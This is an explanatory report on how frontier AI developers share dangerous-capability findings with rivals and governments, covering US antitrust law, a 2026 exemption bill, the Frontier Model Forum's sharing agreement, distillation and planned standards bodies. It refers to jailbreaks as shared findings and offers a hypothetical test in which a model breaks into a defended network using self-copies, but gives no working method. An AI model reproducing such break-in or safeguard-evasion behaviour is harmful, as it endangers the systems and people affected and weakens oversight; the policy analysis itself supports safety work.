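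Some critics also object to the NSA's role. Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill to put a civilian agency in charge, told readers of Nolan's newsletter in August that AI oversight belongs where people can see and question it. After reports that officials had told CAISI, the civilian testing body, to stop publishing its research, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House on 26 June. He supported the NSA's work but asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Publication lets developers and researchers without security clearances see the results.

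The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) contains the most detailed proposal for changing the order. It accepts that the benchmarks will stay classified. Its main objection is that the NSA both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistaken designation that delays a harmless model or a missed one that lets a dangerous model through.

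In a memo, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These centres already do classified work for the Department of War and take no money from the AI companies. A centre would report whether a model exceeds the threshold, or that the result is undetermined, along with its methods and the limitations. The NSA's director would still decide. The federation suggests budgeting $30 million to $75 million for the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that.

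The "undetermined" option would be an improvement, because it would stop officials from treating a weak negative result as proof that a model is safe. But the centres would be more independent of the AI companies than of the government, since the department that funds them also contains the NSA. Their reports would also be classified, so A might still not learn why its model was covered.

The memo's second proposal is that NIST, the standards agency, publish criteria for trusted partners after taking public comments. It cites a 2021 partnership between CISA and industry that never published its membership criteria and drew its first members largely from big cloud and security companies. CISA's own advisers later urged it to explain how to join. Published criteria would be of little use to an attacker and would help a small utility find out whether it could get early access. They would not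 help B learn about a danger in its own model. To do that, the government would have to give every frontier developer an unclassified description of the capability and tell each one at least which part of the test its model had passed.

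## When competition law forbids rival developers to exchange findings

Developer A's staff could warn developer B's staff about a finding directly, without going through a government. In the United States, the main legal obstacle is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an 1890 statute that prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. The Justice Department can prosecute violations as crimes, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

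### What counts as an illegal agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only when two or more independent parties agree on something. If a developer finds that its model can help make a weapon and decides alone to hold the model back, it hasn't broken Section 1, even if a rival later does the same for its own reasons. The agreement doesn't have to be in writing. A jury can infer one from what the companies told each other and how they then behaved, so a message between rivals can be evidence of an agreement even if it contains no promise.

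*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes two standards by which courts judge agreements. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering any justification. Courts judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. If the defendant then offers a justification, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful arrangement would have achieved the same benefit.

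An agreement among rivals to limit output is ordinarily illegal per se. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court repeated that rule and struck down the NCAA's limits on televised college football. But it judged those limits under the rule of reason, because rival teams can't put on a football season without agreeing on some things. AI developers would struggle to claim the same treatment, since each can build and sell a model without the others.

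### Exchanging information without promising anything

Rivals can also break Section 1 just by exchanging information. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), 18 companies shipped about 90% of the cardboard boxes made in the south-eastern United States. When a competitor asked, each would reveal the latest price it had charged or quoted to a particular customer. The Supreme Court found a violation, although none had promised to stick to a price. A few sellers dominated the market and buyers chose mainly on price, so sellers who knew one another's prices tended to match them.

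Nine years later, the Court said in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges are not illegal per se. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices their competitors were offering. The Court recognised that exchanging prices can make a market more competitive, so judges have to consider the industry's structure and the kind of information exchanged.

*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) gives the most practical guidance. An Exxon employee alleged that 14 oil companies had exchanged details of what they paid their professional staff, and a federal appeals court let her case proceed. Sotomayor, then an appeals judge, wrote that an exchange is more suspect if the information is current or about the future, specific to particular companies, or unavailable to the public. It is also more suspect if the companies meet to discuss the information.

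A confidential warning from A to B has most of these features. It has to be recent to be useful, it concerns a particular company's model, and it is secret by design. There are also very few frontier developers. The best argument for allowing the warning is that all three cases were about prices or pay, whereas learning that a certain prompt defeats a safeguard gives B no reason to charge more or compete less hard.

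The usual ways of making an exchange legally safer don't work well for dangerous-capability findings. Until 2023, US agencies had guidance that treated some surveys of prices and wages as safe. It was written for health care but widely used in other industries. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five companies had to contribute, with none supplying more than a quarter of any figure. A three-month-old warning could reach a rival developer after it had released its own model, and an average over five developers would hide little.

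### Four messages on a scale of risk

How much legal risk A takes depends on what it tells B.

| Message from A to B | Likely legal risk |
| --- | --- |
| "This prompt gets past our safeguards and may get past yours" | Low |
| "Our unreleased model beats experts on this virology test" | Low to moderate |
| "We plan to release that model on 3 March" | High |
| "We will hold our model back if you hold back yours" | Very high, possibly illegal per se |

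The first message is a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. B can use it to repair its own product, and it reveals almost nothing about A's business.

A capability score is harder to classify as competitively sensitive or not. Once developer A has released the model, its rival B can often measure the score itself. Before release, the score shows A's progress, and B might invest less if it learns that A is behind. A could reduce this risk by telling B only that a frontier model has passed a named weapons test, leaving out general ability scores and anything about the product.

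A release date is competitively sensitive information, meaning that rivals could weaken competition by exchanging it. If B knows that A won't release a model until March, B can safely take longer over its own. B doesn't need A's release date to run a weapons test. It may need to know when A will disclose a flaw that affects them both, but A can give that date without mentioning its product plans.

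The promise to delay is the riskiest because it looks like an agreement to limit output. Felstead shows that the risk depends on how a pause is designed, using a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which other developers pause work on similar models after one model fails a test. There is little antitrust concern if each developer decides for itself, but a court might hold a formal agreement illegal per se. The features that would make a pause work, such as notification, verification and penalties for leaving, are also good evidence of an agreement.

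A single company's pledge can later become an agreement. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI before OpenAI does. A promise only to stop competing might be unilateral, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, which would create an agreement between the two.

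A message can mix these categories. Suppose an engineer at A writes, "Our new model failed the weapons test last week, so we're holding it until March," and a counterpart at B replies, "We'll probably wait too." A's message contains both a finding and a release date, and B's reply could be the start of an agreement. A would be safer sending only the finding and leaving B to decide alone what to do.

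### Why safety is a weak defence

A and B might argue that they delayed their models to protect the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's ethics code barred engineers from competing for jobs on price, and the society claimed that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In a passage Felstead quotes, the Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good for the public, so a defendant couldn't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself was dangerous.

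Felstead sees some merit in the argument that frontier AI is different because its possible harms are catastrophic and would fall largely on people who never bought the product. A court might therefore be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins only after a failed test. But a company's lawyers have to consider that finding out could involve years of litigation.

The decision is less of a problem for the first two messages. A developer that passes on a jailbreak can argue that the exchange makes both products better and leaves both companies free to compete, so it isn't asking a court to accept less competition in return for more safety.

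### The *Buist* lawsuit

Four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They seek treble damages and an injunction, and they want to represent other paying subscribers across the country (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

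The alleged agreement was made mostly in public. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together. He wrote that the government would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. The plaintiffs allege that the leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly agreed with him that day (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

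The plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Stan notes that they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and that they don't claim the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs also use the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk. If courts accept that reasoning, a developer that openly asks whether it may share something could be giving evidence against itself.

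To survive a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs must allege facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, because companies can reach the same conclusion independently. The public replies help the plaintiffs, but executives can endorse a slower pace without promising any specific action. A class action filed in September would ordinarily still be in its early stages in December, so for now the case is more useful as evidence of the risk of being sued than as a guide to the law.

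The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that companies may ask Congress or the White House for rules. They object to a private agreement among competitors. On that view, one company could tell another about a dangerous capability, as long as the two didn't jointly decide how fast to proceed.

### When a forum or a regulator could be the hub

Rivals can reach an illegal agreement without speaking to each other. In hub-and-spoke collusion, a central party (the hub) deals separately with each competitor (a spoke) and arranges for them to act together. Separate deals with the hub aren't enough to prove a conspiracy among the competitors. A plaintiff also has to show an agreement among the competitors themselves, which lawyers call the rim.

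Toys "R" Us was the hub in a case that a federal appeals court decided in 2000. The retailer got big toy makers to stop selling some of their products to discount warehouse clubs. They didn't want to give up those sales alone, so Toys "R" Us assured each one that its competitors were doing the same. A developer that would pause only if its rivals paused has a similar incentive not to act alone.

A forum that passes A's jailbreak to its members isn't arranging any restraint. It could become a hub if it told B that A would delay a release if B did the same, then told A that B had accepted. An outside tester could also become a hub. Felstead considers a version of the pausing scheme in which every developer signs a separate contract with one auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. He thinks this is easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still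 restrict another company's output.

A regulator could also act as the go-between. Suppose an official telephones A, B and C, tells each that the others are willing to wait, and asks all three to hold back their models. The federal agency would not be liable under the Sherman Act, but the companies might be. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court replied that officials can't grant immunity that Congress hasn't authorised.

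The companies would be much safer if the official had legal power to order the delay and used it. If each company stops because the law requires it to, there is no agreement between them. Felstead therefore thinks a statute requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution, but is unlikely in the near term. B is protected for the same reason when a regulator learns of A's finding and orders B to run a test.

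Voluntary government schemes don't have this advantage. A company can decide on its own to give the government the 30 days' early access that Executive Order 14409 invites. But if several companies wanted to give government testers 60 days, and each feared losing ground by doing so alone, agreeing on the longer period might break competition law. Schnabel and Crane raise a similar case in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

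### The European rule

The EU's equivalent of Section 1 is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, so two companies can break it without an agreement if they knowingly replace competition with practical cooperation. The EU's Court of Justice held in *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009) that one meeting can be enough. If a developer receives a rival's confidential release plan and stays in the market, the court will presume that it took the plan into account, even if it said nothing in reply, unless it proves otherwise.

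Article 101 allows an agreement that promotes technical progress if consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable, and substantial competition remains. This exception could help developers that test models together, but a developer would struggle to show that a safety test required an exchange of release dates.

### Guidance and older statutes

Most of what a developer wants to tell a rival about a danger is probably legal to share, but its lawyers may want more certainty. Schnabel and Crane report that employees of leading developers often blame in-house lawyers' antitrust worries for the lack of collaboration, and the Frontier Model Forum's director gave Congress a similar account. Much of this evidence comes from people who want legal protection, and Schnabel and Crane concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also discourage collaboration.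 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models they had already released. Felstead suggests they might have limited the tests this way because they feared regulators.

In 2000, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave American companies guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including "safety zones" for arrangements the agencies were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines as outdated in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chair. One safety zone covered collaborations with no more than 20% of the market, and another required at least three comparable research efforts outside the group. An arrangement among all the frontier developers would probably have failed both tests, so the withdrawal has a limited effect on them.

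In 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several organisations, including RAND, asked them to cover AI safety. As of early August, the agencies had issued nothing on AI security.

A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security points out that these procedures often take months, which is too slow for an urgent warning. They would work better for a standing arrangement. The Forum, for example, could ask in advance about a form for members to report dangerous capabilities, then send each warning without waiting for a new answer.

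The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research by requiring courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason and by letting companies that notify the government limit damages to the actual loss. Developers could use it to build a common weapons test. The Act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect developers who agree to a delay. Its notification procedure also suits formal ventures better than a researcher's urgent message to a counterpart at a rival. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow output limits that are linked to specific safety triggers, limited in time and subject to review.

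Cybersecurity offers the closest precedent. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a statement that antitrust law should not obstruct legitimate sharing of information about cyber threats. But an agency's statement can't stop a customer or a state from suing. In December 2015, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange certain cyber threat information for cybersecurity purposes.

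That Act might protect the first of the four messages, because it covers methods of defeating a security control, and some jailbreaks arguably fit that description. It would be much harder to apply to a score on a biology test. Congress let the Act expire at the end of September 2025, then revived it in November only until 30 January 2026. A developer that wanted to rely on it in December 2026 would first have to confirm that it was still in force.

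### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced a bill modelled on the 2015 Act on 23 July. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six risks:

1. theft, copying, development or weaponisation of AI by a "covered nation" such as China, in a way that seriously threatens national security;
2. substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
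3. serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
4. a substantial loss of people's ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system;
5. AI improving itself, or other AI, in a way that creates one of the first four risks;
6. vulnerability to unauthorised access that creates one of the first five risks or benefits a covered nation.

The second item covers the typical dangerous-capability finding. Companies could exchange information and assistance about any of these risks if they acted in good faith and exclusively for a security purpose. An action would still count as exclusively for security if an insubstantial part of it had another purpose. A company that received information would have to use it for security and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. B's safety team could therefore read A's test results, but B would need a way to keep them from the people who plan its products.

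The bill would also protect agreements to delay or limit the development, testing or release of AI. Before acting on such an agreement, the companies would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. They wouldn't need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for the delay.

Both protections are affirmative defences, so a company that was sued would have to prove good faith and exclusive purpose. That discourages abuse, but a developer might win only after expensive litigation. The attorney general could ask a court to stop conduct that failed this test, or conduct that was meant to improve safety but was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

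The bill states that it doesn't permit price fixing, market allocation, monopolisation, boycotts or exchanges of price and cost information, but this safeguard applies only to the section on sharing information and not to the section on coordinated delays, where the risk to competition is greater. A company that used a delay as cover for a boycott would probably still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but extending the safeguard to both sections would remove the doubt.

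Another provision would make the notices less useful for safety. The Justice Department could use them only to decide whether to seek an injunction, and couldn't release them to the public. If A and B gave notice that they were delaying two models because both could help make a biological weapon, the department apparently couldn't use the notice to have C's model tested. A and B could still tell CAISI about the danger themselves. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, names CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum as bodies through which companies could coordinate, although the text of the bill doesn't mention either.

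The U.S. Senate version is S. 5105. The House version, H.R. 9914, went to the Judiciary Committee the day it was introduced. Supporters have also tried to attach an exemption to larger bills, including through Representative Bob Latta's House *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). The subject was still under debate in mid-November.

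### The argument over an exemption

Schnabel and Crane have an interest in the bill, since their Law Reform Institute drafted an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors. They argue that the 2015 Act may have changed little about what companies could legally share, but removed doubt about what was legal. They want the same certainty for AI, including for small developers that can't afford long legal reviews and don't belong to the Forum. They would protect coordinated delays because a company that takes longer over safety testing can lose business to one that doesn't.

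*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) also supports legal protection but opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI developers. It lists several kinds of cooperation that could reduce risk without a pause, such as telling rivals about incidents and near misses. It argues that any mechanism for joint safety decisions should be narrow, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

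Ferguson is more suspicious. Speaking in a personal capacity in September, he said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He thinks the regulation could keep new competitors out and the exemption could let established companies cooperate. His concern was the combination, and his earlier dissent leaves open the possibility that he would support new guidelines.

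Other opponents have been blunter. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and propose another way to organise safety talks. An October Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reports a similar suspicion within the administration, this time of a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

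Some antitrust specialists think developers already have enough legal room to cooperate on safety. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law allows more joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published experts' views on whether companies that coordinate a slower rollout need special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another cited *Professional Engineers* and doubted that agencies or courts should weigh safety against competition at all. The Chamber didn't say how many people answered, so its survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how common each view is among specialists.

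The experts were asked about slowing down, and most of the political opposition is also to slowing down. Sharing a jailbreak or a test result raises far less concern about competition, and Congress could protect the exchange of information without protecting joint delays. The bill protects both, so opponents of a coordinated slowdown have a reason to vote against legal protection for ordinary warnings.

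## What the Frontier Model Forum's members share with each other

Developers A and B may already have an agreement that lets them exchange findings. On 28 March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (FMF)'s *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all of its member companies had signed one. The FMF's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

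The FMF's mandate had included setting up a channel for members to share information since its launch in July 2023, and it spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with members' experts and lawyers. It also tried some smaller exchanges, helping to notify researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on threats it had seen. These were easy to start with because the information was already public.

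The agreement is voluntary. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the FMF's executive director calls it a "side agreement" to which every member is party. The FMF has not described any duty to share a particular finding, or any deadline for doing so. A member can apparently comply without telling the others that its model could help someone make a weapon.

### What the agreement covers

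Anything that members share has to fit one of three categories.

| Category | The FMF's examples | What A might send B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws | Jailbreaks, adversarial inputs, poisoned training data | A prompt that gets past A's safeguards |
| Threats | Possible attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Details of a group that tried to break into A's systems |
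| Capabilities of concern | Abilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, or models acting autonomously | Test results showing that A's model helps a beginner make a pathogen |

A dangerous-capability finding counts as a capability of concern, and a developer has less reason to share one with a rival than to share a jailbreak or a threat. A developer that shares a jailbreak may get one in return, and an attacker who targets one developer may later target the other. But sharing a capability finding reveals how strong the developer's product is, possibly before its release.

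### Limits on use

The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine purposes for which a member may use the information it receives. Five are defensive: detecting threats, improving safeguards, monitoring for misuse, repairing weaknesses in the company's own systems and preparing for incidents. The other four are testing models, safety research, developing models more safely and writing internal safety policies.

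If companies A and B had only a confidentiality agreement, B could not publish A's elicitation method, but it could quietly use the method to build a better product. The FMF's list is meant to prevent this by limiting use. A limit on use is harder to enforce than a limit on disclosure, because leaked information is often found somewhere it shouldn't be, while misuse within a company may leave nothing for an outsider to notice.

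Suppose developer A tells developer B that its model broke into a well-defended network after testers gave it software for keeping notes over several days and dividing the work among copies of itself. B's safety team builds similar software and tests B's model with it, which the agreement allows. A month later, a colleague on B's product team asks one of the testers why B's coding agent keeps losing track of long tasks. The tester knows a good answer from A's report. If she refuses to discuss note-keeping software, her colleague may guess why.

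B could reduce the problem by giving A's method only to testers who don't work on products, and by keeping the test software away from the product's code. But the engineers who are best at getting a model through a long task are probably building the product, so B would be testing without them. The safety team would also have to tell whoever decides whether to release the model that it becomes much more capable with this kind of software, which is a strong hint about how to improve the product.

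The limit works better for files than for ideas. B can keep a collection of jailbreaks on a restricted server, record who opens it and delete it later, but it can't do the same with an idea that a researcher remembers.

Some permitted uses also improve the product. The FMF lets a member use shared information to create synthetic data for fine-tuning, as long as the aim is to close a known safety gap. B sells the fine-tuned model, so it may gain commercially without breaking any rule.

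The antitrust bill of July 2026 and an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee in June both allow an insubstantial amount of use for other purposes. This is more realistic than requiring perfect separation, but the wording leaves unclear whether "insubstantial" refers to quantity or value. One remark to a product engineer would be a tiny part of B's use of A's method but might be worth more to B than all the tests.

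If A suspected a breach, it would have to show that B's product had improved because of A's method rather than B's own research. That would be very difficult for any method that combines familiar techniques. Outsiders don't know whether the agreement lets A inspect B's records or penalises a member that breaks the rules. A cautious developer would therefore share jailbreaks fairly freely, might share that its model had passed a weapons test, and would withhold any elicitation method that gave it a commercial advantage.

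### What members have shared

The fullest public account is the Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It states that members have successfully shared "the covered information". Read literally, that phrase includes capabilities of concern, but the update's specific examples are security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols.

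The FMF has also used the agreement to develop resources on dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask, such as how a virus infects cells. The resources include guidance on models' answers to these prompts and datasets for testing those answers. In May, the FMF said the sharing had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it did not say what they were.

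Neither the text of the agreement nor the number of exchanges is public. Outsiders also don't know whether any member has used the agreement to tell another about a dangerous-capability finding. The FMF would have good reason to keep the details of a weapons finding confidential, so its silence doesn't show that no such exchange has happened. But it could publish the number of exchanges in each category without revealing anything sensitive, which would show whether members share capability findings at all under the agreement.

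The FMF's more recent work has also concentrated on jailbreaks. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the FMF had proposed a common severity scale, similar to the CVSS ratings that security specialists use for software flaws. The scale takes account of how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Such a scale might have helped in June, when Anthropic and the US government seemed to disagree about the seriousness of a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. It would help less with a finding about the underlying model, for which each company still sets its own thresholds.

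Membership also limits sharing. Just Security points out that the FMF doesn't include SpaceXAI or any startup or smaller company. No Chinese developer belongs either. If B is one of these companies, A's warning to the other members won't reach it.

The FMF plans to try voluntary sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It also wants to explore sharing with governments, and to distribute safety tools that are too sensitive to publish. It has given no dates for these plans.

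### The distillation case

The best-documented use of the channel concerns distillation, the training of one AI model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately, for example to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American companies object when foreign developers collect outputs from the companies' models on a huge scale, in breach of the terms of service. Meserole warned that a copy made this way can acquire the original's capabilities without its safeguards.

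When a developer finds a dangerous capability in its model, models distilled from it, meaning trained on its outputs, are obvious candidates to share that capability. Just Security reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said the Chinese company Moonshot AI had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. If he is right, a finding about Fable's underlying model would be a reason to test Kimi K3. It wouldn't prove that Kimi K3 has the same capability, because Fable's safeguards should have kept most dangerous answers out of the material Moonshot could collect.

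Early in 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed large distillation campaigns against their models. In April, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter in reporting that the three companies were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect distillation attempts.

Pooling information helps because each company may see only part of a campaign. A group could open accounts with three developers and spread its questions among them, so that its traffic looked ordinary to each one. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has suggested that companies could compare signs that accounts are connected, where the traffic comes from, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Sharing these would not tell a rival how to build a better model. A hash is a short code computed from a text.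 If two companies have the same code, they have almost certainly received the same prompt, and they can find this out without showing each other the prompt.

Even so, antitrust concerns limited what the FMF discussed. Meserole told a House subcommittee on 4 June that it had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" to even discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). He also said the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, and he thought distillation was part of the reason.

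In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export-control law. He also asked when information that a company volunteers to a government agency might become public. The FMF has a policy against lobbying, and Meserole said he wasn't arguing for particular policies, but the FMF's members would benefit from that guidance. Still, there is little reason to doubt his admission that his own organisation had not discussed an urgent problem.

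His testimony is evidence of what the lawyers feared, but it doesn't show that the discussion would have been illegal. The legal risk depends on the countermeasure. A court might see a boycott if three companies agreed to refuse the same customers, but it would have much less reason to worry if one company told the others how to recognise automated accounts.

Distillation should have been one of the easier subjects for rivals to discuss, because outsiders were doing it, it hurt all three companies, and in April the Trump administration had promised to help companies coordinate against it. A company gains less from sharing a dangerous-capability finding about its own model, since the main beneficiary may be a rival. But such a finding is easier to share in one way, because the rival can respond by testing its own model, without the two companies having to agree on joint action.

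Governments need some of this information too. Toner (2026) argued before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that companies must not use intellectual property concerns as an excuse to withhold information that could help governments. Toner also recommended measures that protect against more than distillation, such as sharing threat intelligence, because foreign companies can also obtain secrets through break-ins and insiders.

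### Cooperation outside the Forum

By September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had confirmed at a briefing in Washington that the company was working on safety with two other FMF members, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He said that collective safety was more important than getting an antitrust exemption, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026). He compared the arrangement to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades.

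The comparison is incomplete because the US aviation regulator takes part in the airlines' main programmes for sharing safety data, whereas Lehane described cooperation among companies. The companies haven't said publicly what they exchanged, so it is unclear whether they had become more willing to take legal risks since June or had chosen subjects that carried less legal risk. The antitrust lawsuit that subscribers filed later that week may have made them more cautious again.

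The same three companies have also been planning a permanent body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that their talks began before Dario Amodei called for coordination in his essay of 12 September. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

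*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the planned authority, SAFA, is modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and can fine or expel brokers. SAFA would have no such supervisor, and the companies hadn't said what enforcement powers it would have.

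Google, OpenAI and Anthropic originally wanted federal oversight. In *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, 李 (2026) writes that the White House drafted an executive order for a joint public-private body. The plan stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on industry standards before the government got further involved.

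SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors. In late September, the working group hadn't decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for everything frontier models now require, but nobody had settled how SAFA and CAISI would divide the work. The group was still considering candidates for chief executive and other senior posts, some of whom it hadn't yet approached.

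Meta and many other developers of open models would probably escape the first round of evaluations, although SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Their initial absence would be a serious gap, because a finding about A's closed model is especially urgent for a developer about to release a similar open-weight one. Some people in the industry worry instead that SAFA's standards could keep out competitors, particularly open-model developers.

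### Whether a regulator would hear about a finding

Suppose a member company of the Frontier Model Forum finds that its unreleased model can help a beginner make a biological weapon, and warns the other members. Five competitors would then know about the danger, but no one would have to tell a government. As the Forum has cautioned, a reporting duty triggered by such warnings would discourage companies from sharing them.

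A legislature could avoid that problem by making the finding trigger the duty to report. Developer A would have to report what its own tests found whether or not it had warned anyone, so warning developer B would create no extra obligation. The duty should probably not extend to B. If B had to report every warning it received, it might ask A to stop sending them.

Without such a duty, the government depends mostly on A choosing to tell it. Meserole said in written testimony that many frontier developers have voluntary channels to the US government, including CAISI, so A could brief officials directly. At the June hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said the country was fortunate that Anthropic had alerted the government and major companies before making Mythos widely available. He objected to "crossing our fingers" that the next developer would do the same.

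Meserole told the same hearing that AI progress had surprised policymakers three times in three or four years: with ChatGPT, with DeepSeek, and with Mythos and GPT-5.5. He said experts had expected all three. For example, in early 2025 researchers predicted that the top score on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% in early 2026. Most leading models were then scoring around 80%, and Mythos reached 93%. Officials could have foreseen the general trend from public data, without a confidential channel. But they could not have learned from the trend which company's model could do a particular dangerous thing, or how its testers had found out.

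A regulator with the power to demand documents, such as the EU's AI Office, can also ask B what warnings it has received. B's promise of confidentiality to the FMF probably wouldn't excuse it from answering a lawful request, and the regulator might learn of a finding that A never reported. But if regulators did this routinely, members would have a reason to warn each other by phone or not at all.

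SAFA's planned rules on incident reporting might not cover a dangerous capability found before it causes harm. Its tests could be more useful, because if SAFA examined several companies' models with the same methods, it might learn before any government did that they had the same dangerous capability. But the plans reported in September didn't require SAFA to tell a government.

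## What government testing institutes learn and what they may pass on

The United States once required developers to report dangerous-capability findings to the government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order applied to companies training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the model learned mainly from biological sequences. They had to report their training plans, protections against theft and red-team test results to the Commerce Department. Until NIST, the standards agency, wrote guidance on testing, the results had to cover four subjects: biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

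A company had to report a capability even if its safeguards kept users from using it. But the order didn't require testing, so a developer that never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons had no result to report.

Under the Defense Production Act, officials must also keep information confidential if the company that supplied it asks them to, unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. An official could have read developer A's confidential report and then questioned developer B, but could have sent B the report only if the president had made that decision.

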